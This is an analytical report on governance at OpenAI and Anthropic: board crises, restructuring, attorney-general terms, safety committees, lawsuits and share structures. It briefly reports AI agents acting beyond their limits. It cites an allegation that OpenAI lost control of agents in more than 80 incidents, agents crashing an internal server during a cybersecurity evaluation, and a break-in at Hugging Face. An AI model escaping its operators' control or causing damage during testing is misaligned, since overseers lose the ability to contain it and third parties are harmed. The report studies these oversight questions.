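On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

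The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she soon supported Altman's return. Talks about bringing him back failed over the weekend. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, and within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

Employees then published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. Many also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a sale at that price depended on the staff staying.

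Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors were the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman accepted an outside investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

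### What the dispute was about

Reuters reported that week that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery, linked to a project called Q*, that they thought could threaten humanity. The story encouraged the idea that the directors had acted because AGI was close. Other commentators described a fight over whether to slow down or speed up.

Later evidence has weakened both accounts. Shear, whom the board had hired, wrote within days that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. OpenAI stood to benefit from that conclusion and never published the full findings.

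The testimony in Musk's lawsuit mostly agrees, and comes from people with less reason to protect the company. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Murati. At the 2026 trial, she complained about Altman's honesty over a safety review, and Toner and McCauley said the board could not rely on what managers told it. No director said in the reported testimony that the board had acted because AGI was near.

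Safety was still part of the dispute, because the directors thought managers had hidden things from them, including safety matters such as Microsoft's unapproved test in India. Whatever pace of release a board prefers, it can't tell whether a release is safe if it can't trust the information it gets. The crisis is therefore better evidence about whether a nonprofit can supervise a company than a dispute over speed would have been.

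### Why the directors gave way

The board was able to use its legal power to remove Altman within an afternoon, and no court or investor reversed the decision. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though it also thought Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The directors could have refused to resign. According to the employees' letter, the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The Charter, read literally, might support that. But Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models, owned the servers they ran on, and was offering to hire the staff. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". If the directors had stayed, much of the team would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no duty to follow the Charter.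 So even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have resigned.

Supporters of the theory of drift treat the episode as proof that staff and suppliers can defeat a protected board. They are largely right, but the directors also weakened their own position. They had no successor the staff would accept, and they never explained themselves to the people whose support they needed. Publishing a documented case on the first day might have kept more of that support, although the pending share sale would still have given employees a financial reason to oppose the board. Toner and McCauley drew a wider conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

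### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan in May 2025, after critics objected in the open letter and the two attorneys general intervened. So the nonprofit kept control of the company, though investors still got rid of the caps on their profits.

*State of OpenAI 2026* (2026) gives the ownership at the time of the change, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion. New shareholders have since diluted the earlier ones. The Foundation's current share in the table is an estimate based on its stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in a funding round that closed in March 2026.

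| Holder | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About 23% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About 25% |
| Amazon | – | About 5% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | About 47% |

Removing the caps on investors' returns cost the nonprofit most in the case where AGI produces an enormous windfall, which OpenAI's founders had in mind. Under the old terms, investors would have collected roughly $250 billion before the nonprofit received the rest. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the caps, and would now receive $78 billion with 26% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion under the caps, but would now receive $260 billion. These figures exclude the nonprofit's warrant, later dilution and the yearly growth in one of Microsoft's caps.

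The break-even point is about $338 billion. Investors who value the company at $852 billion presumably expect it to pay out far more than that over its lifetime, so by their forecasts the charity gave up a lot of money. In return, it gets its share from the first dollar of profit and can sell stock to fund its work years earlier.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It would keep that power even if its economic share fell to 5%. The Foundation can also remove directors. The memorandum with California applies the word "sole" only to appointments, so it doesn't rule out someone else also having a right to remove directors, but the Foundation would choose any replacement.

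### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General set out the state's terms in a memorandum with the nonprofit dated 27 October 2025. These are the ones that matter most for safety:

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money "or any other interest" |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security |
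| 10 | The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but can attend all the company's board meetings and see its papers |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even for a model within OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| 13 | The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board |
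| 19 | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or weaker rights to appoint directors |

Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection, and Not For Private Gain found that it contains an equivalent for each of these paragraphs. Delaware's role matters because OpenAI is incorporated there, so Delaware law defines its directors' duties.

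Paragraph 8 is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation. Suppose a director thinks that a model has a small chance of helping someone attack a power grid, and that holding it back for three months would lose $3 billion in sales. In most public benefit corporations she could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but at OpenAI she may not consider them at all. She may still consider how the delay affects the mission, so if she believes that OpenAI's lead is good for humanity, she can reach nearly the same conclusion as if she had counted the sales.

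The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides that. It has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the SSC must approve, for example, a new way of testing a model before release, or a contract with the Pentagon.

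Several of the protections only require OpenAI to give notice. The nonprofit must tell California before it makes a material change to the SSC's authority, but the state's attorney general cannot veto the change. He can object or go to court, and under paragraph 20 he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the major changes covered by paragraph 19.

### Who can go to court

Only the parties to the memorandum can enforce it, which in practice means the attorney general. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. An employee who thinks the directors put revenue first cannot sue under it, and neither can someone harmed by a model. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company, which the nonprofit is supposed to supervise, signed the memorandum for the nonprofit.

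This is still an improvement on the Charter, which no outsider could enforce directly. An attorney general can demand documents and doesn't need OpenAI's shares to keep their value. But the attorneys general of both states are elected and have many other companies to watch, and a court would struggle to determine what a director was considering when she approved a release.

California's first lawsuit over OpenAI's safety practices seems to avoid that problem. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. Reports of the complaint don't mention the memorandum. Under the competition law, he can point to public statements he thinks were false, which is easier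 than proving that directors considered money when they should not have. For example, he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The fines are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once, they would total $400,000. Courts may count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. The more serious demands are for orders to change how OpenAI works and to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

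OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards it had published since July. The court has not yet decided whether any of Bonta's allegations are true. Bonta named the nonprofit Foundation as a defendant, treating it as partly responsible for the conduct it was meant to prevent.

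### The Safety and Security Committee in practice

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) started with little independence. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members (Fortune, 2024). By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

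The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial on 12 May 2026. He said that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic, found this encouraging, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, or for how long. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays were short and cost OpenAI little.

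No comparable evidence has emerged for the second half of 2026. The SSC oversaw OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI has not said whether it told the committee about the warning signs beforehand. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is also unclear who made the final decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to the company.

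The Hugging Face break-in also showed that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, cannot prevent a model from causing damage while the company is still testing it. The SSC's broader mandate covers "model development and deployment", and the approval right may extend to tests, but the committee can only stop a dangerous test if somebody tells it about the test in time.

Enforcing the mission depends on having staff, and the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time directors, has few of its own. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to supervising the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His remark is consistent with the nonprofit's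 hiring, but he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant that the nonprofit leaves safety to the company.

The committee must therefore rely largely on OpenAI's employees to report problems to it. In October 2026, three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies a week after the company fired them. They said in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outsiders within the rules as they understood them.

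The dismissed employees' letter gives only one side of the dispute, and the company may have had good grounds for dismissing them. But a committee without its own investigators loses information if researchers become afraid to raise concerns, and this could happen even if the dismissals were fair.

OpenAI has since strengthened the committee in one respect. In September every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the committee and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the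 second nonprofit-only director that the memorandum required. Christiano can assess technical evidence himself, which should make it harder for managers to reassure the committee with a summary. But he also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he has to recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI. Most members of the full nonprofit board also still sit on the company's board.

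### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor. He sued in a California court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He argued that he had given tens of millions of dollars on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity for the public's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had broken this promise and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. In 2025 the judge dismissed some of his claims, including false advertising, but let others go ahead, including fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at another person's expense).

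In January 2026 Musk's lawyers estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained between $79 billion and $134 billion. In April Musk asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board. This made the case look more like an attempt to protect the mission, though Musk also owned a competing AI company. OpenAI had countersued, claiming that his legal campaign was meant to slow it down.

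On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued too late. A plaintiff must sue within a fixed period, which usually starts when he knows, or should know, about the harm. With a three-year limit, for example, a suit filed in August 2024 would fail if Musk should have discovered the breach before August 2021. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019, a year after Musk received the draft term sheet.

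The jury could have reached that verdict whether or not it believed what Musk said about the broken promise, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI breached its mission. The judge had also ruled that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the trial, so the jurors did not assess whether OpenAI develops AI safely.

Musk said he would appeal. If an appeals court decides that he sued in time, there would probably be another trial, because no jury has decided the rest of the case. The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general. California's attorney general, who declined to join the suit in April 2025, can bring his own claims, including claims about conduct after the restructuring, which Musk's case did not test.

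### The plan to sell shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets the American securities regulator review a company's prospectus before investors see it, but doesn't oblige the company to list its shares.

In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He added that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. But the company also had a financial reason to wait. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that it might hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Both reasons could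 be genuine, since a safety scandal would also lower the share price.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. EconoTimes doesn't name its sources, so the figures are uncertain. If they are right, OpenAI will be negotiating with reluctant investors while it decides whether its next models are safe.

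A listing would not by itself take control away from the nonprofit. Buyers of ordinary shares would have no vote on directors unless the Foundation approved one, and the Foundation would have to notify California before giving up its own rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing.

A stock market listing would change who can sue OpenAI. Under Delaware law, shareholders suing over how a public benefit corporation balances profit and mission must together own at least 2% of it. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock, which few investors have. For a listed company, the threshold drops to $2 million of stock. A pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could then sue OpenAI for neglecting the public, and a hedge fund could sue it for neglecting shareholders. The hedge fund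 should lose if the case concerns safety, because on safety questions the directors may consider only the mission, but it could argue that a particular delay had nothing to do with safety.

Listed companies must publish their most important contracts and warn investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if misleading statements lose them money. Listing OpenAI could therefore make the SSC's contract public. It would also make it more expensive for OpenAI to exaggerate how safe its models are, since shareholders would have their own reasons to check.

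The effect of a stock market listing on employees is harder to predict. In November 2023, their chance to sell shares depended on a single deal, which the board put at risk by firing Sam Altman. After a listing, they could sell gradually, and those who had already sold would have less reason to fight a board that slowed the company down. But employees who still held shares would see the price fall within minutes if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halted a major model.

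### If the committee ordered a long halt

If the SSC блокed a model in 2027 that would have raised OpenAI's revenue by a quarter, and held it back for six months, the company would lose about $6 billion in sales, based on its revenue level in November 2026. The committee would be in a much stronger position than the board was in 2023, because it has a written right to halt a release, the company's directors may not consider the lost sales, and stopping one model is less of a shock than dismissing a popular chief executive. Some employees would probably support the committee, since 394 of them had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to Korbak and colleagues.

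If managers wanted to overturn the decision, they could ask the full nonprofit board to reduce the committee's authority. Most of the nonprofit board's members also sit on the company's board, but the process would be slow and public because the nonprofit would have to notify California first, and the attorney general could ask a judge to intervene.

Replacing the directors would be easier than changing the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The 2023 crisis ended when three directors resigned, and the memorandum doesn't require the nonprofit to give notice if that happens again. If Kolter and Christiano left under pressure from staff or investors, the remaining directors would have to find another chair who did not sit on the company's board, and eventually a second director who also did not. They could choose people more willing to release the model without changing any of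 the powers that the attorneys general had set out for the SSC.

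## Whether Anthropic's trust and founders can resist shareholders

Anthropic is already a listed company, whereas the powers of OpenAI's nonprofit have yet to be tested by a stock market listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, under rules that stop the people who buy them from outvoting the founders or choosing most of the board. By early December the shares had been trading for just over two weeks, so shareholders have had little time to become impatient. The written rules and Anthropic's earlier behaviour are therefore better evidence of whether the trust and founders can resist shareholders than anything that has happened since the listing.

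### Five kinds of share

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. A day earlier, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, gave an expected price range of $70 to $78. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Of this, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

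Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock. A price above the expected range is some evidence against a large discount, though nobody knows what the stock would have sold for without the company's mission.

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which it first described publicly in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October:

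| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
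| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Classes T and F consist of one share each, and the two shares control different things. The trust's power over board seats does not count towards the general vote, and the founders' 50.1% does not help them elect the trust's directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The founders' votes are out of proportion to what they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. A founder could give away 98% of those shares and still have a say over the Class F vote, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute that vote.

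The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, and Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them are therefore enough. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are cast in the same proportions as Class A's, so the public in effect decides. With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote could only deadlock if somebody abstained, but if one founder left, the other six could split evenly. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

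Investors agreed to much of this in advance. The founders had no extra votes before 2026, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve giving them some. Anthropic warned new buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

### The trust and its directors

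Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's power to choose directors grew in stages. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), it now chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' share normally determines who fills the other three seats.

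In October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who has advised the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this view. Any of the four could ask a chief executive hard questions, but none made a career in AI safety, the first kind of expertise on Anthropic's list. They could hire experts or choose directors who know the subject. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis,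 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trustees can advise Anthropic and replace directors who ignore them, but they do not approve models. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has a written right to halt a particular release.

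### Who can overrule the trust

The trust began with a way for investors to escape it. Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to amend its terms:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
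- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The lawyers called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe" that protected investors against the trustees. The supermajority required to use it would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and a firm commitment mattered more.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune described an academic paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

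The details were hard to check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. In October the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops examined the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

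The listing seems to have changed whose votes matter most. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Popular AI describes the employees' Class E shares as carrying votes on "specified protections", which fits his reading. The public's shares can never reach half of the general vote, so outside investors couldn't win a supermajority of that vote without the founders.

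This better protects the trust from a hedge fund that wants faster releases, but it does much less to protect it from Anthropic's own leaders and staff, who also own shares.

### If shareholders oppose a six-month delay

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic's board wants to hold back a model for six months, and every public shareholder objects.

Shareholders could not vote on the release itself. They could propose a resolution or try to replace directors, but they would lose as long as four founders supported the delay. Even if the founders changed sides, shareholders could replace only three of the seven directors, because the trust's four directors would stay.

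The shareholders could also go to court, since about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price would meet the $2 million threshold for suing a listed public benefit corporation. They would probably lose, because Delaware law protects an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it. Still, Anthropic's directors have to weigh the lost profit, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do on safety questions.

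Shareholders could instead sell their shares. A falling share price would embarrass managers and make employees poorer, but Anthropic could afford to delay a model. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. If the model would have raised revenue by 25%, a six-month delay would cost $8.4 billion in sales. That is a little over 3% of the combined total of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand before the listing and the almost $118 billion, before fees, that the two share sales brought in.

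Suppliers and lenders could put more pressure on the board than shareholders could. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times its cash. Citing contracts filed with the prospectus, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Google used that right and the delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose access to more than three times as much money as it lost in sales.

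The chipmaker Broadcom's notes, which cover rent on Anthropic's chips, would add to the strain. The interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic owed the full $42 billion, six months' interest would add about $1.9 billion to its debt, whether or not it had a new model to sell.

Google holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Broadcom bought some in November. Anthropic gives no votes to these suppliers, but their influence never depended on votes, a problem that the theory of "superstakeholders" predicts. Anthropic has some protection because it buys from several suppliers and has capped Amazon's stake at 12%, but it can't pay for its current plans without continued growth.

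### If the founders want a release that the trust's directors oppose

Now reverse the dispute. The founders believe a new model is safe enough, and the four directors chosen by the trust disagree.

The trust's majority on the board depends on keeping its four seats filled and its directors united. If all four attend and vote together, they defeat the founders' side by four to three. But in early October one of those seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors on each side. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided an evenly split vote on a release while the seat was vacant.

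The directors also need to hear about a release in time. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule that a decision on a risky model must go to the board. A board can normally insist on making that decision, but managers have to tell it that there is one to make. OpenAI's directors did not hear about ChatGPT's release in time.

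If the founders released the model anyway, the directors could order them to withdraw it or dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could not vote out the trust's directors, since only the trust can remove them. Their best option would be to win over the employees and try to overrule the trust.

Anthropic's employees would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's in November 2023, except that they would have a formal vote on some matters as well as the power to leave. It is hard to guess which side they would take. A higher proportion of Anthropic's staff than of OpenAI's or Google's signed "Pacing the Frontier", so many might support the directors. But they also own shares in a newly listed company, and many have worked with the founders for years, while few probably know the trustees well.

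Anthropic's structure is much better at stopping shareholders from forcing a release than at stopping the founders from making one. The trust might win a dispute with the founders, but it would need a full board, early information and staff willing to accept its decision.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus is much more conventional than OpenAI's early investment documents were. Lichtenberg quotes its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) as routine engineering. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

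Anthropic's filing describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" at the company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They often are, since customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. But a prospectus should prepare investors for the cases where they aren't. An investor who expected safety and growth to go together would have more reason to feel misled by a six-month delay than one who had read the purple-box warnings in OpenAI's 2019 investor paperwork.

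Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it wants the rest of what "Pacing the Frontier" called for to apply across the industry. He also says Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the work of improving AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

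In July, Amodei signed a statement warning about this process. His position is consistent if he thinks a race to automate AI research is dangerous and Anthropic has to take part until everyone stops. But shareholders have put more than $90 billion into a company that told them its survival depends on that race. If a future agreement with other labs required Anthropic to slow its automated research, investors could say it was giving up the plan they had funded.

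Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought Anthropic had left itself a lot of discretion. In the AP story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wonders whether American labs will rethink their models' guardrails, the limits on what a model will help with, if Chinese competitors offer models that answer anything. A company can defend almost any decision as good for humanity in the long run, including loosening a guardrail to stay in the lead.

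### The promise to pause

Before it went public, Anthropic had already changed a promise that could have slowed its work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. If its models became more capable faster than it could build those safeguards, Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. This was one of the clearest commitments any leading lab had made, because it applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

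Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It kept the required safeguards but wrote that it might lower them if another developer had already passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk.

In version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic gave up the promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who signed off on the change, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. Anthropic kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

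Kaplan's argument has some merit, since stopping alone would mainly have put OpenAI or Google ahead. But that was foreseeable in 2023. The original promise was valuable because it would apply even if rivals continued, and Anthropic withdrew it as that became more likely.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were about competitors, and it had no public shareholders at the time. Even a board protected from investors can decide that a promise has become too burdensome to keep. Anthropic's trust could not have been expected to prevent the change, because under the early versions of the policy, the board could amend it after consulting the trustees, who had no veto.

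### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic held to a different principle in the same week that the new policy took effect. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to allow every lawful use, but Amodei refused.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

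The contract's full value is about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. The label was a much bigger threat because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude too. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were pressing it to calm the dispute. This is the best-documented case of investors objecting to a principle that was costing the company money.

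Anthropic sued the government that month. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before the end of March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

The Pentagon showed that a government can punish a lab for its principles, which no arrangement of share classes could prevent, but Amodei refused to give it the permission it demanded. His refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim in the blog post *The Filing*, by thesythesis.ai, that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance".

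The dispute did not drive investors away. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation at the end of May. Some customers may have admired the refusal, so its long-term cost is hard to estimate.

The episode is weak evidence about the trust, because the founders made the decision before they had any special votes and the trust played no known part in it. It is better evidence about the founders, who accepted a serious financial risk when they could have given way. But they refused to let somebody else use a finished model in two particular ways, which is an easier test than holding back their own best model while a rival sold a similar one.

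### Whether founders are a good safeguard

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and defenders of the structure can point to their decision to hold back Claude in 2022. If ordinary shareholders had controlled the company in February 2026, they might have replaced Amodei with someone willing to sign the Pentagon's terms.

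Founders' control also protects against takeovers, the subject of the original theory of amoral drift. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Musk had offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. Anthropic's directors can weigh the public interest in such a case, and a bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would still not control the company.

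Investors are used to founders with extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because the founders share control of the board with a trust that has no money at stake.

At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it. The pledges leave the founders with less to gain personally from a rushed release, though they may still want the money for the causes they support. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit.

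The founders' Class F votes would help them resist shareholders who wanted more caution as well as those who wanted a dangerous release. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, notes that Anthropic is using its status as a "controlled company" to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee.

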